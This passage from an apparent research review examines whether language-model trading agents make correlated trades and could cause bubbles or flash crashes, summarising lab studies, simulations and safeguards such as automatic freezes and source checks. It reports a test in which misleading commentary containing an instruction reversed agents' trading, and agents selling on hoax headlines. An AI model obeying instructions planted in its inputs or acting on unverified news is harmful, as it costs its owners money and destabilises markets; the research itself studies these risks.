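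People who build their own agents have more freedom, but their agents may still be similar. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, free financial data is limited, so many home-made agents rely on the same few feeds. Of the 15 academic designs the paper examined, 12 used the same family of language models. The most popular design had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

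A star is only a bookmark, so the star count does not show how many people trade with the design. None of the seven designs with published code could place an order without further work, and anyone who adds that ability can also switch to a different model. There are also many alternatives, since Xia and colleagues found 80 studies testing systems that output trades.

People who copy a trading agent can copy its way of working as well as its model. In TradingAgents, a well-known open-source design, some agents analyse news, prices and company accounts, others argue for and against buying, and a trader and a risk team make the decision. Two people who run it unchanged on the same share will give their agents the same questions in the same order, whichever model they choose.

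Customers' instructions can make agents with the same model trade less alike, by giving them different holdings, strategies and timing. How far this offsets what the agents share is unknown. Robinhood's figures do not show which shares the agents trade, how many orders they place or which outside models they use, and public trading records do not identify orders from AI agents. Without that information, nobody outside the brokerages can calculate how closely the agents' orders are correlated.

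## Do language-model agents make the same trades, and does that do harm?

In experiments, language models that receive the same information tend to trade alike, even when different companies built them. This brings prices closer to fundamental value when the information is sound, but pushes them away from it when the information is misleading. The models copy other traders less than people do, but some still create bubbles by chasing rising prices. All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests and simulations.

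### Copying and independent agreement

Two traders might sell the same share at the same time because one saw others selling and joined in, even though its own research suggested the share was cheap. Economists call this herding. Or both might have read the same report and separately concluded that the share was overpriced, in which case each would have sold regardless of what the other did.

To test for copying, an experimenter has to change what a trader sees other traders do. Testing for independent agreement involves giving several traders the same information separately and comparing their answers. A test for copying would find no problem with agents that never imitate anyone, yet those agents could still all place the same order and use up the bids as quickly as agents that copy, even if other traders' orders were hidden from them.

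### Measuring agreement between models

Ross and colleagues tested whether language models independently agree on trades. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

Some agreement is useful, since sensible traders should all buy an underpriced share. To set this aside, the researchers estimated how much each model usually bought for every dollar of underpricing, a figure they called λ. They then split each trade into two parts:

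trade = λ × (value − price) + remainder

The first part corrects the mispricing. The remainder is whatever else the model did in that scenario.

Suppose model A usually buys 0.5 shares for each dollar of underpricing. If the stock is underpriced by $20, model A's correction is 10 shares, so if it buys 13, its remainder is +3. Model B usually buys 0.3 shares per dollar, so its correction is 6 shares, and if it buys 8, its remainder is +2. Both models bought more than the underpricing explains, perhaps because both were responding to a rising price. If their remainders often have the same sign in the same scenarios, the remainders are correlated and will add up instead of cancelling out when many agents trade.

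Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability. This held whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, or with ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. MMLU-Pro scores and whether two models came from the same company together accounted for 58% of the variation in these correlations. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference by itself.

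This suggests that using a leading model from another company might not make an agent very independent. But the sample is small. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not separate pieces of evidence and the significance tests probably overstate the certainty. Ross and colleagues list eight models in an appendix, two from each of four companies. Any seven of those include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing a company.

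The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging across more models could not bring it below 0.010, the floor on risk described earlier. Dividing the floor by the single-model variance gives an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging many models reduces variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders. Kohli's estimate for AI financial advisers was similar, but Kohli assumed how similar the models were, while Ross and colleagues measured it, though in test scenarios and not in real orders. Individual decisions would probably be less correlated, because averaging five answers from each model removes some of its randomness.

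The remainder also includes any sensible response to the price trend or to analysts' opinions, so a correlated remainder is not necessarily a shared mistake. If every model limits the size of its orders when the gap is very large, the remainder includes the effect of that limit too.

Ross and colleagues argue that more capable models can make a market riskier, but their panel of scenarios supports only part of this argument. The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance of the remainder, and greater capability could raise the correlation while lowering the variance. For example, if better models raised the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 but halved the variance from 0.02 to 0.01, the floor would fall from 0.008 to 0.006. The researchers acknowledge that the outcome depends on which change is larger, but they report a single floor for all the models together, so their results do not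 show that the floor rises with capability.

They also don't establish why capable models behave alike. It may be because models trained on similar data learn to respond to the same features of a situation, or because companies train them towards the kinds of answer that people prefer.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

To test how agreement affects prices, Ross and colleagues simulated markets lasting 100 rounds. The fundamental value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each market contained agents that were copies of a single language model, alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The researchers gradually replaced the noise traders with agents until only agents and the market maker remained.

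When the agents had sound information, the price followed the value more closely as their share grew. The table shows the results for markets without noise traders. The last column comes from the test with misleading commentary, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of Flash Lite.

| Model | Shares bought per $1 of underpricing | Remaining price error, sound information | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
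|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% (Flash) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

Of the three models, Gemini had the lowest general test scores but kept the price closest to value, while Sonnet had the highest scores and left the largest pricing error. The ranking by pricing accuracy matched how strongly each model traded on a gap between price and value. In this market, a model's general capability was a poor guide to how well a group of its copies would price a share.

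In the commentary test, every agent received the same eight comments each round. Neutral comments pointed in different directions and did little harm. The misleading comments all claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to use a lower figure. The agents' behaviour then reversed, as the jump in value from 100 to 120 illustrates:

1. The price is still near $100, so the share is about $20 too cheap and the agents should buy.
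2. The agents accept the comments. If $120 is 25–30% too high, the share is really worth only about $92–96.
3. At $100, the share now seems overpriced, so the agents sell.
4. All the agents have read the same comments, so few of them buy. Their combined sales push the price down, further from $120.

Adding more agents now made the price less accurate. When the agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

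This is good evidence that a shared false input can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but the test was severe. The comments included an instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in their input. The agents had no independent source to check the claim against, and nobody in the market knew it was false.

The test also provides little evidence about whether more capable models are more dangerous. The panel compared different models, but each simulated market used copies of one model, which would have been similar at any level of capability. The researchers also did not test their formula's prediction that adding more agents without increasing their total share of the market leaves the risk unchanged.

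The harm was also different from a flash crash. Once the price has fallen to the agents' mistaken estimate, they have no reason to keep selling, so the price should stay roughly there while they believe the comments. A flash crash needs selling that continues past that point, or bids that disappear. This market had only one asset and a market maker with a fixed spread, so bids could not disappear. The researchers also ran each condition with commentary only three times and each condition without it only five times, which is too few to reveal a rare extreme fall.

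### Do language models copy other traders?

Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied copying directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, using language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal, white or blue, that is correct 70% of the time. White suggests the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests 0. The trader also sees the current price and all earlier trades, then decides what to do for each colour. A trader who buys on white and sells on blue is using its own information, while one who joins the majority whatever the colour is herding.

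In one of the two main versions, the market maker adjusts the price fully for the information in earlier trades, so it always pays to follow the private signal. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has any information, so it adjusts the price too little, and joining the majority can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee (2026) published detailed results in an updated version of the study. The model figures are averages across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. For the professionals, the split between joining and opposing the majority is an estimate. The table leaves out errors and a few cases with no majority.

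| Decision | Professionals, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | Professionals, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal on both colours | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow it on one colour, otherwise don't trade | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Join the majority on both colours | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority on both colours | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
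| Don't trade on either colour | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

In the slow-adjustment version, herding would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they did not herd. Their written explanations suggest that they ignored the information in earlier trades. In one round, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal to calculate that the asset was worth 70 if the signal was white and 30 if it was blue, so it chose to buy on white and sell on blue. But the earlier trades were strong evidence that the asset was worth 100. Including them raises the expected value to 96 on white and 83 on blue, so the best choice was to buy on either signal.

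The models could also learn to herd. Hansen and Lee told them when joining the majority would be profitable. The models then joined it in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15. A firm that adjusts its agents to make more money might therefore unintentionally teach them to copy others.

Language models may also copy one another when they have no other basis for a choice. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments in which 50 agents each began with one of two randomly assigned letters, then repeatedly saw everyone's current choice and chose again. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always ended in complete agreement, although nobody had told them to conform. The letters meant nothing, so the agents lost nothing by agreeing and had no private information to ignore. An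 agent that sees a price plunge without any news would be in a somewhat similar position, but it would also be risking money.

Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI might lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. That conclusion doesn't cover agents that make the same trade without copying each other, a case they deliberately left out of the study. The models' most reassuring result was that, in the slow-adjustment version, they followed their own signal on both colours in 97% of decisions. This looks less reassuring when agents share their information, because two agents with the same signal would almost always have made the same trade. The agents traded differently mainly because the experimenters had drawn a separate signal for each of them.

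Suppose 100 agents always follow their signals and the asset is worth 100. With separate signals, about 70 agents buy and 30 sell, so the buying outweighs the mistaken selling and moves the price the right way. If all 100 agents receive one shared signal, there is a 70% chance that they all buy and a 30% chance that they all mistakenly sell, even though no agent has copied another. Human professionals would probably act less uniformly, since only about half of their decisions consistently followed the signal.

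Real agents may be closer to sharing one signal than to receiving 100 separate ones. Commenting on the study at a conference, Liu pointed out in *AI and Financial Stability* that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asked what would count as private. Liu also questioned whether the behaviour of professionals before 2009 was still a good benchmark, and suggested that finance experts who helped train the models might have explicitly taught them not to herd.

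Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how agents could make the same mistake without copying each other. When they changed the signal colours from white and blue to green for good news and red for bad news, the models followed the signal on both colours 99% of the time. When red meant good news and green bad news, this fell to 51%. In a quarter of decisions, the models got both colours backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good news. The instructions stated what the colours meant, but the models had apparently absorbed the usual associations from human writing. Models trained on much the same writing could share other habits like this, which might appear only in unusual situations.

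### Why some agents still create bubbles

Agents that rarely herd can still overprice an asset together. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) and *Dissecting AI Trading* both tested language models in a market where groups of people often create bubbles.

In the main tests, 20 copies of one model traded with each other. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout, and the agents had enough information to work this out.

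Both studies reported the average squared difference between price and value. The table gives its square root, which is easier to compare with a share worth 14.

| Traders | Typical price error, Henning and colleagues | Typical price error, *Dissecting AI Trading* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
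| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | 0.03 |

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models trade more rationally than people, whereas *Dissecting AI Trading* emphasised how closely they reproduce human bubbles. The results conflict less than the conclusions. Some models priced the share almost perfectly and others created large bubbles, but even the worst model's typical error was only about half the human traders'. The choice of model matters, and an update can change the result completely, as happened between the two versions of Llama.

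The same two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made errors about six times as large in *Dissecting AI Trading*, which is harder to explain. The studies used differently worded instructions and a different number of rounds, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. Nobody has isolated the cause, so for now a finding that a model is stable should count only for the set-up in which it was tested.

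*Dissecting AI Trading* also examined whether copying caused the bubbles. Its agents wrote notes about their plans and lessons, and another language model scored these notes from 0 to 1 for signs of 20 patterns. When the price was above value, the agents' notes on lessons scored 0.21 higher for speculation (buying an overpriced share in the hope of reselling it for more) and 0.18 higher for following the price trend. The score for herding rose by only 0.003, which could easily be due to chance. The notes may not reveal what determined the agents' decisions, but they did predict later orders.

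This helps to reconcile the bubbles with the lack of herding in Hansen and Lee's experiment. Their traders earned the difference between the asset's final value and the price, and could not resell the asset, so they had no reason to forecast its price. When agents can resell, a rising price can seem like a reason to buy, even to an agent that knows the fundamental value. The price also reflects everyone else's trades, so agents that follow it can influence each other without seeing each other's orders.

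The agents' habit of projecting past price moves into the future would strengthen this effect, especially as the habit was more pronounced in longer-term forecasts. *Dissecting AI Trading* also found that the agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors had in earlier research. People who expect a fall often do nothing, because they are busy or unsure. If many agents make the same forecast and act on it promptly, the market loses the protection this inaction provides.

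### How a shared forecast comes true

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied forecasts more directly, using a market in which six participants do nothing except predict the price. Their average forecast for the next round sets the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, or 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. A wrong forecast that everyone shares therefore turns out to be nearly accurate, and because participants earn more for accurate forecasts, they profit from agreeing on it. However, the fixed dividend pulls the price back towards 60, so a bubble forms only if the participants extrapolate price rises aggressively.

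In an earlier experiment with this market, five out of six groups of people created bubbles. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 language models in groups of six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three rounds. Four models created a bubble in every run and one in 40% of runs. Seven created no bubbles but still made systematic errors. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout.

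Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require moderate capability, because a weak model cannot extrapolate an accelerating trend and a strong one works out the fundamental value and keeps trading on it. Qwen3-14B fits this explanation well, since it created bubbles with step-by-step reasoning switched on but not with it off. OpenAI's o3 fits less well, because it is stronger than o3-mini, yet both created a bubble in every run.

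If the pattern holds, today's much stronger models should price an asset like this correctly when they trade only with each other. But Saxena and colleagues found that capable models behave differently among trend followers. They put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. It first forecast 60 and earned less than it could have because the price was rising, so it switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It then averaged 536 points per round, compared with 388 for the others, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. A GPT-5 Mini agent in the same position also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and it reduced the swings.

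Bubbles could form even when most of the models were stable on their own. Only two of six models created bubbles among their own copies, but a market with one agent from each model produced a bubble in 26 of 50 runs. Some of these bubbles began after 25 calm rounds. Testing each model separately would have missed this danger, because the stable models changed their forecasts in response to the others.

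## Can a few hundred similar agents crash a simulated market?

In a simulated market for one thinly traded share, 200 to 300 language-model agents were enough to cause a flash crash after a single false headline. For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena measured how three language models trade, then placed hundreds of agents with the same habits in one market. Mixing the models hardly helped, and varying the agents' timing mainly raised the number needed for a crash. Automatic limits outside the language model worked much better. Crashing a real market would probably take far more agents, partly because each simulated agent held $30,000 of the same share.

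### How three models traded one position

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions and answered each one three times. Each description named a stock (Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil) and gave its recent prices, which had moved between −6% and +6% over five minutes. The agent owned 300 shares, which it either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold.

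All three models sold in response to the report, and they almost always sold the whole position. DeepSeek and Gemini did so every time and Luna in 77% of cases. Without the report, their behaviour differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already at a loss. Gemini bought in up to 67% of cases when a share it had just acquired fell, but sold in up to 33% when the position was at a loss.

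Wang and Saxena checked whether these sales depended on the wording. They replaced the report with a cut to the company's profit forecast or the resignation of its chief executive. They also tried a prompt modelled on designs like TradingAgents, with a risk manager urging caution. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for every combination, and Luna in at least 20. With the cautious prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 cases, so the headline caused most of the sales.

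Selling would be reasonable if the report were true. The models also couldn't check a second source, although they could have held their shares. The researchers therefore replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices, naming the source each one appeared under. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about the technology company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
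| Tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna's caution about one kind of false news did not reliably carry over to another. It chose to hold in 318 of its 324 answers about the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those answers it explained that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex press release, and it usually sold on the report of an SEC investigation, even though that report had no source.

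Gemini's answers show another limit of testing with famous hoaxes. The tweet in the table refers to "the President". When the researchers restored Barack Obama's name from the original, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. Gemini had probably recognised the event from its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax.

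### The simulated market

In the simulated market, one stock trades for an hour in one-second steps. Its underlying value stays at $100. Each second, the price changes by the net number of shares bought or sold times the price impact, plus a small random movement. Price impact starts at $0.0004 per share and rises with the price's volatility over the previous minute, up to five times the starting level. This rise simulates how bids disappear in a real crash.

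Value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell 80 per second for every dollar it is above. They have unlimited money and always value the share at $100.

Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds. The researchers chose this interval because TradingAgents took slightly over 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. The agents do not all decide at once. On its turn, an agent buys or sells with the probability measured for its model, given the recent price change and its own profit or loss. If it sells, it sells all its shares in one order.

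Wang and Saxena tested whether these fixed probabilities were a fair substitute for a live model by having Luna make each agent's decision in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the fixed probabilities.

The researchers introduced three kinds of shock ten minutes into the hour:

- **A false headline** about an SEC investigation reaches about 93% of the agents. It lowers the price by only 0.1% if there are no agents.
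- **A sell program** sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Alone, it lowers the price by 2.6%.
- **An outside crash** begins when a larger program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Alone, it lowers the price by 9.2%, about as far as the market fell in May 2010.

They counted any fall of at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash, and repeated most settings 50 times with different random movements.

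### Why so few agents are enough

After the headline, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The results for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. Yet 200 agents own only 60,000 shares, half as many as in the sell program that the market absorbed.

Wang and Saxena explain this by the speed of the selling and the size of each order. The agents' orders all arrive within one four-minute decision cycle, while the program takes ten minutes. A short calculation can separate the two effects. Under steady selling, the price falls until value traders buy as fast as others sell. Value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar of underpricing, so the fall in dollars is the number of shares sold per second divided by 80.

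| Sellers | Shares sold | Shares per second | Expected fall at a steady rate | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program | 120,000 | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% fall |
| Outside crash | 220,000 | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% fall |
| 150 agents | 42,000 | 175 | $2.19 | Crash in 30% of runs |
| 200 agents | 56,000 | 233 | $2.92 | Crash in 92% of runs |
| 300 agents | 84,000 | 350 | $4.38 | Crash in all runs |

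(The agents' totals exclude the roughly 7% who never see the headline.)

The formula predicts the two programs' effects almost exactly, but it underestimates the agents' effect. If they sold at a steady rate, even 300 agents would not push the price down by 5%. A group of 150 agents sells more slowly than the program but sometimes causes a crash.

The rest of the fall comes from the size of each order. An agent's 300 shares lower the price by 12 cents in a calm market. With 200 agents, an order arrives every 1.3 seconds on average, but some orders fall close together by chance. These clusters make the price more volatile, which raises price impact, until a single order can lower the price by up to 60 cents. Five orders arriving almost together can then lower the price by $3 before value traders respond.

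Two of the researchers' other tests support this explanation. With 200 agents, no run crashed when price impact stayed at its calm level. No run crashed either when each agent split its sale into four equal orders over one cycle, even though the agents sold the same number of shares in the same time.

Clustering matters less with 400 agents because they sell about 467 shares per second, which would lower the price by $5.83 even at a steady rate. In one run, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, until the orders began to arrive. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought.

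In runs like that one, the agents sold 63% of their shares at prices at least 5% below value, which left their owners worse off. With 400 agents, owners ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares, and with 800 agents they lost 10.5%.

### Shocks without a headline

A false headline can make all three models sell at once. When the shock is only a fall in price, the choice of model matters much more. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents of each model.

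| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sell program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Outside crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna's agents ignore price changes, so they add nothing to either fall. DeepSeek's agents start selling once their positions are at a loss. With 200 of them in the market, the otherwise harmless sell program led to a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 it did so in 94%. They also make the outside crash much deeper. In one run, their orders arrived near the end of the large sale, when the price might have started to recover, and pushed it from about $91 to $82. With 800 agents, the average fall was 23.7%.

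Some of these figures are uncertain because the researchers estimated each probability of selling from only nine answers. When they resampled the answers, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the outside crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The evidence that Gemini agents can cause a crash without a headline is therefore much weaker than the evidence that DeepSeek agents can.

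When DeepSeek's agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%. At the slower pace, most agents can decide only once or twice while the large program is selling. When they decide every 60 seconds, early sales can lower the price, push more agents into a loss and trigger further sales before value traders have corrected the first fall.

The agents also overreacted when the news was real. Wang and Saxena cut the share's value by 8% to represent true bad news. With 400 agents, the price fell to between 9.6% and 11.1% below the new value. So an agent can be right that a share is worth less and still lose money by selling at the same time as the others.

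### What variety changed

Wang and Saxena tested several variations of the agents, with 400 DeepSeek agents as the main comparison. Each figure comes from 30 to 50 runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Agents | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents | Outside crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all alike | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
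| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personas | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Different numbers of shares | 100% | 100% | 18.1% |
| Sales split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Sales split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Mixing models made almost no difference after the headline, because all three models sell on it. In the outside crash, prices fell less with the mix than with DeepSeek alone but more than with Luna alone, so an owner of Luna agents would have had no reason to want the mix. The mixed result, 12.8%, is close to 12.4%, the average of the three models' separate results, so variety added little protection here.

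The researchers gave each agent a persona by telling it that it was investing for a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader (who follows price trends), a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. The agents investing for savers and value investors held their shares after the headline, which cut DeepSeek's rate of selling from 100% to 67%. At that rate, a group of 200 agents contains only about 130 likely sellers, too few to cause a crash in most runs, but a group of 400 contains about 270, which is enough.

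The personas also created a new danger. Luna never sold on price alone under the original instructions, but it did when acting for a momentum trader. With all five personas, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a crash in every run, up from none, and deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. This matches the earlier loop-gain calculation, in which a new strategy helps only if it doesn't add to selling when prices fall.

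Varying the size of the agents' holdings gave no protection. Most agents held between 110 and 560 shares, but the average was still 300, so the group had just as much to sell.

Uneven timing helped most. When the agents' decision cycles ranged from one to ten minutes, the share of headline runs that crashed fell from 100% to 13% with 400 agents. With 600 agents, it was 97%.

A rough calculation suggests why. In the run described above, orders began to arrive four minutes after the headline, as if each agent took a full cycle to turn the news into an order. If so, orders from agents with uneven cycles arrive anywhere from one to twenty minutes after the headline, and the peak selling rate is about 31% of the rate with equal cycles. So 400 agents with uneven cycles sell about as fast as 123 with equal cycles, and 600 sell about as fast as 185. In the original test, crashes became common at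 a number of agents between 123 and 185.

Real agents' orders may arrive closer together than those in the simulation. According to 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that lets an agent repeat an instruction, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. If many owners choose the same time of day, their agents could trade at nearly the same time.

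### What stopped the crashes

Controls outside the language model protected the market better than variety did. Wang and Saxena tested several with 400 agents:

- **An automatic freeze** blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within one minute. It works without waiting for the language model.
- **Hard limits** cap the number of shares an agent can hold and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Like a kill switch, they leave the shares unsold.
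- **A second-source check** prevents an agent from acting on a headline that only one source has reported.
- **The exchange pause** copies the rule that US exchanges apply to large shares. The price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek's agents.

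| Control | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, limits and source check | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the limit based on that average fell too. During the outside crash, trading paused about twice per run, which made the fall smaller but didn't remove the agents' effect.

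Checking a second source worked perfectly against the headline, but only because the simulated headline had no second source. In practice, one news site may copy another's mistake. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The check had no effect when the agents were reacting to prices.

The hard limits stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash, but 6% of headline runs still crashed with these limits alone. After a headline, many agents decide to sell before they have lost any money, so a limit based on losses takes effect too late.

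The automatic freeze was the most effective single control. Its threshold is three times the typical one-minute price movement in a calm market, which here is a fall of roughly 15 to 25 cents, so two agents selling close together can trigger it. The freeze then blocks most of the remaining sales, but it also interrupts harmless trading. In an hour without a shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The Gemini figure is higher because Gemini's agents trade more when the market is calm. False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because real prices make large jumps more often than the simulation's random movements do.

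Loosening the threshold to five times the typical movement reduced these interruptions to 0.2 and 1.5 per hour. Combined with the hard limits, this threshold still kept the deepest fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

Replacing the hard limits with stop-losses at the same 3% threshold caused the share's price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales set off the next, as in the earlier stop-loss example, and the freeze couldn't prevent this because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

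The size of the collapse depends partly on the simulation's price formula. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each at the same moment, the formula lowers the price by 120,000 × $0.0004, or $48, even if price impact stays at its calm-market level. A real market might fall less in response to the same sales.

### Would this happen in a real market?

Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their numbers apply to a thinly traded share. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth. The market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. They point out that 1,500 is only about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood reports.

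Comparing only the number of accounts overstates how close the danger is. Each simulated agent owns $30,000 of the same stock, while Robinhood's agent accounts probably hold less than $2,000 each on average. The 1,500 simulated agents together own $45 million of that stock, equal to about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. Matching even the 200 agents in the original market would take about 3,600 average Robinhood agent accounts, each fully invested in the same stock. Many of Robinhood's agents must also ask their owners before trading, so their sales would be unlikely to arrive within four minutes.

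The simulation may exaggerate how far heavy selling moves a price. Studies of large orders in real markets usually find a square-root law:

price move ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the amount traded, V is the total traded that day and Y is a constant. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found this pattern on the Tokyo stock exchange, with a constant of around one, and *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found it in Apple shares.

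The law implies that the simulated market is small. If the share's daily volatility is 2% and Y is 1, a $12 million sale would lower the price by 2.6% only if about $7 million of the share trades on a normal day. For a share with $10 billion of daily trading, the law predicts that selling all 200 agents' holdings would lower the price by only about 0.05%.

Speed also matters less under this law because, according to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), the size of the price move doesn't depend on how long the whole order takes. Scaled up from the simulated sell program, the law predicts that selling 220,000 shares would lower the price by about 3.5%, but the simulated price fell 9.2%. Under the law, a 5% fall would take about 1,500 agents rather than 200.

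But the square-root law describes the average effect of large orders, and it can be far off in a crash. The sell order at the centre of the May 2010 crash made up 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. With a daily volatility of 2%, the law predicts a fall of about 0.2%, yet the price fell about 3% in four minutes. For a share as thinly traded as the simulated one, the number of agents needed could plausibly be anywhere between the 200 used in the simulation and the 1,500 implied by the law.

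Other assumptions could make the simulated market too calm. Its value traders know that the share is worth $100 and start buying immediately. After a real headline about an accounting investigation, some value traders would wait to find out whether it was true. When the researchers halved the number of value traders, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 18.4% without any agents, and it reached 31.6% with 400 agents.

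The simulated agents had less information than real ones might. Their market descriptions gave no estimate of the share's value, so they could not tell whether a falling price had made it cheap. A real agent that reads company accounts might behave more like a value trader, as Ross and colleagues' well-informed agents did, at least until a headline casts doubt on those accounts.

The market also has no high-frequency traders or market makers. They could help by buying from the agents, but only until they reached their own limits. In *Agentic Limit Order Books*, Rosenzweig (2026) simulated an order book in which agents trained by reinforcement learning supplied the bids and offers, and each tried to keep its holding below a limit. When buying and selling were balanced on average, the book stayed full as long as there were enough of these agents. But if the orders came mostly from one side,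 any fixed number of agents would eventually reach their limits and the book would empty. Agents reacting to a bad headline would produce this kind of one-sided selling.

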